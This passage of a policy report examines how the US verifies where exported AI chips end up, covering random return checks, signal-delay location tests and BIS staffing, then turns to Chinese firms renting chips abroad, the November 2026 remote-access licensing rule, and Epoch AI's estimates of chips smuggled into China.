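They also propose a check that needs no visit. BIS would pick chips at random from a central register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or commercial office. If a data center had secretly sold 5% of its chips and BIS asked for 50, the chance that all 50 were still there would be 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%, so BIS would find at least one missing about 92% of the time. Data centers already remove chips to replace faulty ones, at a rate of about 0.45% a year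 in one group of 1,056 A100s and H100s. But BIS would need secure storage and trained staff at each office. A smuggler who could get a chip back from its Chinese buyer might also meet a 48-hour deadline, since a flight from Shanghai to Singapore takes only about five hours.

### BIS's budget and staff

In June 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers abroad, who monitor compliance for all controlled goods, and it wanted 30 (Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025)). It requested $303 million for the 2026 financial year, partly to pay for these officers, but its budget came to $235 million (Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement*), so it may not have been able to post all of them.

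BIS has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, including 290 more enforcement agents (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*). GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 585 funded positions at BIS in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

The servers that Company-1 bought in the Supermicro case cost about $2.5 billion, more than ten times BIS's 2026 budget. The group allegedly diverted $510 million worth of them in about three weeks, enough to fund BIS for two years. Burnham puts all federal spending on policing export controls in 2025 at $122 million. Given these figures, it is unlikely that 12 officers, or even 30, could visit more than a small share of the data centers that buy advanced chips.

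Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that fines would cover the cost of more agents. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) puts the cost of the 290 agents and 23 support staff at nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 per position.

### What American agencies can do abroad

American agents have no police powers in Singapore, Malaysia or Taiwan, so they cannot search a warehouse, seize servers or arrest anyone there. They need the local authorities' consent to inspect a data center.

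BIS has some leverage when a foreign government blocks a check on a company. Under a policy it adopted in October 2022, after 60 days BIS can begin to put the company on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder. After another 60 days, it can begin to move the company to the Entity List. Prosecutors can also charge someone in an American court and wait for them to travel somewhere they can be arrested.

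Local authorities can do much more, but only under their own laws. Singapore helped BIS check Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore and Malaysia have extradition treaties with the United States, but extradition generally requires that the act be a crime in both countries. Breaking an American licence rule may not be a crime there. Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States, but its prosecutors brought the Keelung case themselves.

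### Prosecution and penalties

BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction or about $375,000, whichever is higher. Kessler called the penalties of earlier years "anemic", and BIS says it imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025.

Two of the largest recent penalties were for sales of chip-design software and chipmaking equipment, not for smuggled AI chips. In July 2025 Cadence, an American software maker, agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties over sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over equipment it had sent to SMIC, China's largest foundry. Both are large companies that depend on American licences and can pay such penalties, which a broker with a rented office often cannot. Lutnick's new agents are therefore more likely to cover their own cost by investigating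 manufacturers than by catching smugglers.

Prison is a stronger threat to the brokers, but only to those American police can reach. Burnham also worries about political interference and warns the administration not to drop cases in exchange for trade concessions from Beijing.

### Methods that could work within a year

Avellar and Grunewald compared ten ways to verify that buyers comply, and they think all ten are feasible within about a year. They favour methods that sellers or private auditors can carry out, because BIS has too few staff and outdated technology. Nobody accredits such auditors yet. The table gives their ratings for every method except one designed for cloud providers.

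| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Low | Not invasive |
| Thorough customer checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Independent audits of those checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Fixed cameras in data centers | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Live video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
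| On-site inspections | High | Invasive |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive |
| Measuring signal delay | High | Not invasive |

The ratings are judgments rather than test results, and some seem generous. On-site inspections, for example, get a "high" despite the Supermicro case. Inspecting by video is cheaper, but a smuggler could replace the feed with an AI-generated fake. An auditor can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code.

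Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the methods, with signal delay as a continuous first check and visits when something looks wrong.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

An advanced AI chip contains a secret key that identifies it. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

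Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so:

Maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Johor, just across the Malaysian border. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 2 ÷ 2 = 200 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

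The chip could still be in Singapore or on a nearby Indonesian island. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, an area that includes both Johor and Shenzhen. A busy network may also have delayed the reply, so the server should repeat the test and use the fastest result.

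An owner can add delay to hide where a chip is, but cannot send a signal faster than light. To make a chip in Shanghai seem to be in Johor, a smuggler would have to extract its key and use it in a device near the landmark, or take control of the landmark. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that private fibre and fast connections could make a chip appear to be elsewhere. This mainly affects systems that assume ordinary internet speeds, which are well below the physical limit. Radio links are faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in air, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and accept a limit of 300 kilometres in the Johor example.

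The method works only when the chip is installed, switched on and connected, so it cannot detect diversion from a warehouse or during shipping. A smuggled chip may never reply, but if BIS has a register of chips that should reply, it can treat a missing reply as a reason to inspect. A successful test does not identify the user, who may be in China, renting the chip remotely.

### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

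In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers can use to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It also created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board. Bloomberg views the overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

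Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, fewer than the 136,000 or more that Megaspeed alone imported. The new requirement should raise that number, but it applies to neoclouds, not all foreign buyers. A smuggler could pose as another kind of company, or install the tool and then remove the chips. Nvidia would notice the removal only if it followed up when chips stopped reporting.

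The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination. The department could choose signal delay or "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The objection seems right, although the department could make the visits unannounced.

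In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security measures senators were considering for the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach three export-control bills. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, but as of 4 December Congress had not released the final text.

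### Objections to location verification

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster has nothing in writing. But developers have already built a basic form of tracking for the H100, and Nvidia is working on one that uses signal delay.

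The cost looks modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. $12.5 million would buy about 400 chips at the average price Company-1 paid. The estimates exclude what customers would spend on record-keeping and false alarms.

Data-center owners may object that the system would reveal how many chips they have and where. The test needs only the chip's identity and the reply time, and does not expose the customer's data or models. A central register of owners and sites would be more sensitive, because a thief who copied it would learn a lot about the industry.

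Any added software also gives hackers something to attack. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building a remote off switch into chips would be "a gift to hackers". Location checks don't need an off switch, and designers can keep the software that responds to them separate from the rest of the chip. The objection applies more strongly to a bill Foster plans to introduce in 2027, which would require advanced chips to have a valid licence before they could operate. If the licensing system failed or someone attacked it, lawful data centers could go down.

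Foreign customers may not trust a chip that sends information to an American company or the US government. Chinese regulators raised this concern about the H20. Publishing the software for outside experts to inspect would address some of these concerns. Customers in the five newly restricted countries might accept the checks in return for faster licence approvals, but BIS has not offered this.

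## Renting restricted chips in other countries

A company in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia that pass every location check. It sends its programs and data to the Malaysian data center over the network and downloads the finished model. Until 19 November 2026 this was generally legal, so a Chinese company that could not buy B200s could rent thousands of them abroad.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. Smugglers risk prison, and licensed buyers need permission from both the US and Chinese governments. Those who rented chips abroad usually needed only money and a data center operator willing to sign a contract.

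### Why renting was generally legal

The EAR control the movement of goods, software and technology. When a customer in Beijing rents a server in Malaysia, the server stays in Malaysia and its owner keeps it. The owner is selling a service, and BIS told the industry in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not in itself an export. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes this position as nearly twenty years old.

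The headquarters test did not change this, because it concerns who receives the chips. For a Chinese company, buying servers to use in a Malaysian building required a licence, but renting the same servers there from a Malaysian owner normally did not.

The finished model could also cross the border freely. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models, but BIS never enforced that control and removed it in November 2026.

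Some restrictions did apply to renting. A seller needed a licence if it knew its chips would help develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles in China, or would serve Chinese military intelligence. American companies and citizens also could not knowingly support such work, even if no goods moved, so an American cloud provider could not knowingly rent chips to a Chinese military intelligence unit.

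The rules were less clear for companies on the Entity List. A supplier could need a licence to sell chips to somebody else if it knew that a listed company would be their end user, but lawyers could argue over whether a tenant that never takes possession of a chip is its end user. iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, has been on the list since 2019. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that iFlytek still rented A100s through third parties.

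### Open tenants and hidden ones

Ordinary commercial customers that rented chips abroad had no legal need to hide that they were Chinese. Many rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, a common arrangement in international business that leaves a record of who owns the customer.

Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that ByteDance leased the chips in Norway through Nscale, a British company that rents out AI compute. The contract was with Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance that provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US share listing did not mention ByteDance directly, although a supporting document listed Spring as a significant customer. Leaving ByteDance's name out of a filing did not make the lease a breach of export controls.

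Other tenants did more to avoid notice. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives holding data for training an AI model. The engineers used about 300 rented Nvidia servers there. Their employer had first rented through a Singaporean subsidiary, then set up a Malaysian company with local directors and an offshore parent.

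This kind of structure was not necessarily illegal, but it made the remaining restrictions hard to apply. A data center operator cannot refuse a military contractor that it believes is a Malaysian start-up. Since November 2026, a large lease has required a licence if the tenant has a Chinese parent company, so tenants now have much more to gain from hiding who owns them.

### How much Chinese companies rented

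The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. It said overseas training had increased steadily since April, when the US government stopped H20 sales. The companies typically leased capacity in data centers owned and run by non-Chinese companies. DeepSeek, by contrast, had stocked up on Nvidia chips earlier and trained its models in China.

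The same month, The Wall Street Journal described a smaller arrangement in Indonesia. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data center. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the chips, in 32 racks of 72 chips each, from Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership links to Inspur.

The most detailed figures come from internal records of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company at the center of the diversion allegations. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carries Reuters' account of 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, which repeatedly list Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, as a customer.

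In one agreement, worth $1.1 billion, Apex added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, for delivery by 28 February 2026. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) In July 2025 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered 249 GB300 "computing modules" from Aivres for $804 million. At $3.2 million each, these are almost certainly racks of 72 chips. Such a rack performs about 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, and:

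249 racks × 180 petaflops = 44,820 petaflops

The match is exact, so Megaspeed probably ordered these racks for Alibaba. They would contain 249 × 72 = 17,928 chips. A second pair of entries also matches. Apex made a $445 million agreement for 2,248 modules, and Megaspeed's subsidiary ordered 2,248 servers with H200s, or 17,984 chips at eight per server.

Two larger entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. If each module and system were also a 72-chip rack, the total would be about 76,000 chips. But both entries amend the same agreement, so they may count some of the same hardware, and they could also include the 249 racks.

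The deposits come to about $3.45 million per rack. Megaspeed's GB300 racks cost about $3.8 million each, including a share of $136 million in additional components. Alibaba may therefore have provided most of the money for the hardware while Megaspeed remained the owner. Renting on those terms is commercially close to buying, even though the law treats the two very differently.

Reuters could not establish which of these deals went ahead, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the necessary licences. The US government has since blacklisted Megaspeed over the risk of diversion. If Alibaba used chips that stayed in Southeast Asia for civilian work, that was probably legal at the time, even if Megaspeed sent other chips to China.

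The largest single lease on record was from Oracle, an American provider. *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026) relays an October 2026 Financial Times report that Tencent had agreed to use 100,000 chips in Oracle's data centers outside China. Tencent's spending on AI had already turned its cash flow negative. Each company named so far as a recipient of licensed H200s had received about 10,000, a tenth of the number of chips in this lease.

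### Kimi K3 and the review it prompted

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored close to Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models on benchmarks. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

Having Blackwells in China without a US licence would mean that somebody had broken export law, whereas using them in Thailand could have been legal under an ordinary lease. It is unclear from the accusation how many chips Moonshot used to train K3, or how much of the training took place abroad.

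BIS's enforcement staff began a review a few days later. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, they started compiling one list of countries where black markets move chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely. Tracking black markets is normal work for an enforcement office, but remote use was legal at the time.

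The leases by INF Tech and ByteDance are better evidence than K3 that Chinese companies could access Blackwells legally. Stanciuc concludes that K3 showed this, but no public evidence shows that Moonshot trained it on lawfully rented chips.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a "know your customer" rule for cloud companies. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The rule would have given officials information about customers but generally would not have stopped those customers from renting. It also would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own servers. In December, The Asia Group wrote in *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) that Commerce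 might update the proposal by the end of the year, but the Biden administration left office without finalizing it.

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It also issued guidance warning that sellers and cloud providers might need a licence if they knew that chips would train models for companies headquartered in China and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance listed red flags, such as a data center that could not show it had the infrastructure to run the chips it was ordering.

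This guidance relied on powers that BIS already had, and it did not restrict most commercial training. The same language model can answer a shopper's questions or help an intelligence analyst, and the operator of a data center in Johor is unlikely to know in advance who will use the model. Six months later, the Financial Times found that Chinese companies were doing more training in Southeast Asia.

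On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of controlled items over the internet or through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS could then regulate the use of a chip even when no chip is shipped or transferred. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advised cloud companies to expect more scrutiny and to improve how they verify customers.

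Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the Senate version, but the Senate had not passed it by BIS's August review. Stanciuc expected Nvidia and other chip companies to fight any limit on overseas access. Commerce had shelved its own draft rules, including one on sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Without the bill, it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud contracts.

### The rule of November 2026

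The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) got around this problem by using its existing power to regulate the supply of chips to data centers. A new section of the regulations, 15 CFR 744.24, requires a license to supply chips that a data center will use to provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. BIS presented this as bringing remote access into line with its controls on physical shipments.

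Suppose a server maker wants to sell 400 B200s to a Japanese cloud company, which will rent all of them to one tenant. Japan is not on any of the lists of countries that need a licence for advanced chips, so only the new control matters. The server maker has to consider five things:

1. *The chips.* The control covers data-center chips in the upper and lower bands and the servers that contain them, so it covers the B200. A reseller cannot avoid it by building the chips into a foreign machine with little other American content.
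2. *The tenant.* The headquarters test now applies to tenants as well as buyers, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou counts as Chinese. It also covers tenants that get the compute indirectly, for example through a reseller.
3. *The amount.* The compute must exceed 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. Here it is 400 × 36,000 = 14,400,000.
4. *The use.* Commercial recommender systems are exempt. Training a language model is not.
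5. *The seller's knowledge.* The server maker needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of these facts, in the EAR's broad sense, at the time of the sale.

If the sale meets all five conditions, the server maker must apply to BIS for a licence, and BIS considers each application case by case. This is more flexible than the January 2025 rule, under which BIS planned to normally refuse licences for direct sales to D:5 countries.

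Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center needs only 758 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, to cross the 12,000,000 threshold. It would need fewer Blackwell chips, especially GB300s, which are very fast on 4-bit numbers.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 201 |

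All the large leases reported so far would be well above the threshold. The multiples below are estimates based on the chips' published speeds.

| Tenant and provider | Reported or inferred size | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Nscale | Over 2,000 B200s | At least 6 |
| INF Tech, Indosat | About 2,300 Blackwells | About 8 |
| Alibaba, Megaspeed | About 18,000 H200s | About 24 |
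| Alibaba, Megaspeed | About 18,000 GB300s | About 90 |
| Tencent, Oracle (cancelled) | About 100,000 chips | About 130 if they were H100s |

A provider cannot stay under the threshold just by dividing a cluster between two buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the compute in "linked data centers", which are sites that their owner has networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The wording also suggests that BIS adds up the compute rented by all Chinese tenants. If so, two Chinese companies that each rented 400 H100s in one data center would together exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises owners of several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

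The control still applies after the sale. If the Japanese company first rents its chips to a carmaker in Nagoya, it must get a licence before renting them to a Chinese customer instead.

Recommender systems select which video, post or product to show someone next. BIS exempts commercial ones, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance can therefore still rent large numbers of chips, provided that it uses them to run TikTok's recommendations.

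### Leases that already existed

A data center that was already providing this much compute to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions". The text requires the data center to have the licence by then, so a slow review at BIS could force it to choose between keeping a current tenant and protecting its future supply of chips.

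The penalty is unusual, probably for a legal reason. If the chips and the tenant stay the same, nobody is exporting, reexporting or transferring anything, so BIS would have trouble proving a new violation. The threat may still work, because a cloud company that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers.

In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese tenants, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". BIS can generally impose penalties for up to five years after a violation, so if those deployments already needed licences, sellers and data centers could owe fines for leases they had believed were legal.

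The companies have strong arguments against any broad claim of this kind. BIS had long treated computing power as a service rather than an export, and the House had passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access. BIS describes the control as "new restrictions", but also as "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS has a stronger case where an older control applies, for example if the tenant was working for Chinese military intelligence. It might also argue that a tenant whose deposit paid for the servers was really their buyer.

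### Nvidia, Oracle and the sellers pull back

Chinese companies had reason to reserve overseas capacity before BIS released the rule, because The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that it was coming. Tencent's $7 billion lease became public about six weeks before the release. Tencent may have been trying to sign before the rule came out, but Chinese companies were also short of compute at home. Signing early would have given Tencent limited protection, because the rule covers existing leases after 90 days.

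On 4 November the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled Tencent's lease after US officials raised concerns. *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a five-year contract for several data centers in Southeast Asia, with about 30% of the price due in advance. Officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also visited Tencent and urged it to support Chinese chips. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither company responded to its questions (Business Standard, *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*, 2026).

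If the report is right, the US government stopped the largest known lease without a formal rule. Oracle is an American company with a large business at home, so it had a lot to lose by refusing. A small cloud company in Jakarta would have had less reason to give up its biggest customer.

Nvidia had begun telling data-center partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes the limit as a share of revenue rather than services. Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave the instruction verbally, that it applied to new contracts worldwide, and that it was uncertain whether partners had to comply. Asian operators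 warned that the limit would hurt their business.

Nscale would have failed this test in 2025, when ByteDance's subsidiary provided 73% of its revenue. But a provider with 10,000 B200s could pass it while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, giving those companies nearly 15 times the compute threshold that BIS set two weeks later.

After the rule took effect, some sellers told neoclouds they would not supply chips if any capacity went to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). This was much stricter than the rule, under which BIS would have let those neoclouds rent several hundred H100s to Chinese tenants without a licence. A seller that refuses to supply any neocloud with Chinese tenants doesn't have to count chips or investigate how a customer's data centers are connected, and it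 probably loses few orders while demand for its chips remains strong.

These refusals are the clearest early sign that the rule is having an effect, though they cover only new chips. In early December, the deadline for existing leases was still more than two months away, so many Chinese tenants could keep using the chips they had already rented.

### The case for allowing rentals

Renting is arguably safer for the United States than selling. The chips stay outside China, so American officials have a better chance of inspecting them. The provider can cut off a tenant that breaks its contract, but nobody can recall an H200 after it has been sold and shipped to China. Rental income also goes to data centers in friendly countries, or to American companies such as Oracle.

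The main reply is that cutting off a developer's access to the data center does not take away a model it has already trained and copied to China. The ability to end a lease is therefore more useful against a company that needs the chips every day to serve its customers than against one that needs them for three months of training.

American policy does not follow either argument consistently. BIS has approved the shipment of hundreds of thousands of H200s to China, where a buyer can keep them for years. Yet a data center in Japan now needs a licence to start renting 758 of the same chips to that buyer. BIS's case-by-case policy allows it to approve leases on terms similar to those for sales, which would reduce the inconsistency.

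### What the rule can reach and what it may miss

The rule should work best against large leases from established providers. Thousands of Blackwells in one place are hard to hide, and the provider depends on Nvidia for future chips. Moving the lease from Malaysia to Norway does not avoid the control, which applies to overseas data centers in every country. A Chinese company that needs 20,000 chips working together will have few places to rent them if the main providers comply.

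Smaller leases can still be useful. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, which its 2,048 chips could complete in about two months. A tenant with 757 H100s, just below the threshold, could do the same amount of work in about five months:

2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 757 chips ÷ 24 hours ≈ 153 days

A company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers. It would struggle to train one large model across all of them because the links between sites are slow. But it could run ten separate experiments, or use the chips to answer customers' questions, and each provider might not know about the other rentals.

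The new control covers exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to apply to data centers inside the United States. A Chinese company could try to rent chips from a Texas provider that bought them domestically. The Remote Access Security Act would address this by covering some foreign use of compute hosted in the United States, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The Oracle case suggests that officials can informally pressure American providers more easily than foreign ones, but they have to know about the lease first.

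The exemption for recommender systems will be difficult to police because a company can switch the same chips from training a recommender to training a language model within a day. The provider can see how much power the servers draw and how much data moves between them, but it usually cannot read the tenant's programs. It may have to accept the tenant's word, much as a chip seller accepts an end-user statement.

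Hidden ownership is probably the rule's most serious weakness. Providers must check who owns or controls a tenant, directly or indirectly, but a well-made front company will have papers showing an owner in Singapore or Dubai. A Chinese start-up could also move its real headquarters abroad and may then legally fall outside the test while employing the same engineers.

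## How many chips were smuggled

No government publishes a count of the chips smuggled into China, and smugglers try not to leave records. A lease of chips in Malaysia, by comparison, leaves a contract and usually some trace in the owner's accounts. Researchers have to estimate the total amount of smuggling from the part that has come to light.

The most thorough study, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute, or roughly what xAI had at the time. The study covers only chips physically in China, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

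These numbers come from a Monte Carlo simulation. The researchers choose a range of plausible values for each thing they don't know, such as the number of sellers. A computer then picks a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. Half of the results fall below the median, and 90% fall inside the interval. The interval is therefore only as reliable as the ranges the researchers chose. Unlike the margin of error in an opinion poll, it isn't based on a random sample.

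Epoch AI made two estimates of how many chips were smuggled. Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and reach somebody in China, so a researcher can try to count the chips either when they leave or when they arrive.

### Scaling up from the known cases

The first estimate starts with the cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or reporters made public. Epoch AI left out attempts it knew had failed. The remaining cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

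| Case | H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 39% |
| All other cases | 30,000 | 11% |

This total could be too high, because courts have not ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may have gone somewhere other than China. It could also be far too low, because it leaves out undiscovered schemes.

Epoch AI corrects for the first problem case by case. In each run of the simulation, it assumes that the Supermicro group diverted between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that Megaspeed diverted between zero and all 50,000 of its missing chips. It then discounts more generally for inaccurate reports, assuming that about 80% of what remains is true (with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%).

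To correct for the second problem, Epoch AI divides by a detection rate, the share of all smuggled compute that has shown up in public cases. Its median estimate for this rate is about 25%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI relied on research on other crimes, which puts detection at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these better guides than drug smuggling, where detection rates are lower, because catching a chip smuggler can also expose earlier deals. An investigator who obtains a broker's invoices, for example, may learn about two years of shipments.

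The result is a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

A simplified calculation, which is not Epoch AI's own, illustrates how much depends on the detection rate. Counting three quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100e, and 80% of that is roughly 150,000.

Total smuggled = credited H100e ÷ detection rate

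| Detection rate | Total implied by 150,000 credited H100e |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 190,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

All four rows use the same evidence, but their totals differ by a factor of eight because of different assumptions about undetected cases.

Epoch AI's study also gives two different 90% intervals for the assumed detection rate. The main text gives 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The note is probably closer to what the model used. Epoch AI uses lognormal distributions for the number of sellers, and if it did the same here, the median would be the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. That is 24.5% for the interval in the note and 28.3% for the one in the main text. The discrepancy matters mainly at the low end of the estimate. Somebody who thinks investigators may already have found most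 of the smuggling should give more weight to totals around 200,000 than the model does.

### Counting sellers in China

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, without using the diversion cases. Grunewald and Fist developed this method in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper for the think tank CNAS, to estimate smuggling in 2024. Epoch AI adopted most of their method.

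Grunewald and Fist started from The Wall Street Journal's count of about 70 distributors. Some of these may have been duplicates or had no chips to sell, and other sellers may never have advertised, so they assumed a range of 38 to 150, about half to double the count.

The number of chips per seller is much harder to estimate. News reports suggested an average of about 200 a year, but also described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800. Grunewald and Fist allowed for an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. Taking the middle of the ranges for sellers and for chips per seller on a logarithmic scale gives about 75 sellers with 1,565 chips each, or roughly 118,000 chips a year.

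If each of the 70 distributors had sold the reported average of 200 chips, they would have sold only 14,000 in total. Most of the estimated volume therefore comes from assuming that big sellers are common enough to raise the average. That is plausible, since the largest deals are the least likely to be advertised, but it is inferred from a handful of orders.

Epoch AI kept the range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and widened it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, because reporters published fewer counts that year. It also assumed that the biggest sellers could handle up to 40,000 chips a year during the H20 ban of April to July 2025, to account for operations as large as Gate of the Era.

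Epoch AI also changed how it simulated sellers' volumes, combining a random shock that affects the whole market with some variation between sellers. Giving every seller the same randomly drawn volume lets one extreme draw produce an absurd total, while drawing each seller's volume separately makes the estimate look far too certain because high and low values cancel out.

Finally, some smuggled chips never pass through a dealer that a reporter could find. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of them pass through such dealers (57% to 96%), so if those dealers sold 410,000 chips, the total would be 410,000 ÷ 0.82 = 500,000. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a deal that a search for chip dealers would probably have missed. According to Chinese financing filings, an online liquor retailer's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a drone distributor,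 which now rents them to Moonshot AI inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings.

This second method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. It has its own risk of double counting, because it adds up each seller's volume and one broker may sell chips to another, who then sells them to a data center.

### Why the combined figure is 660,000

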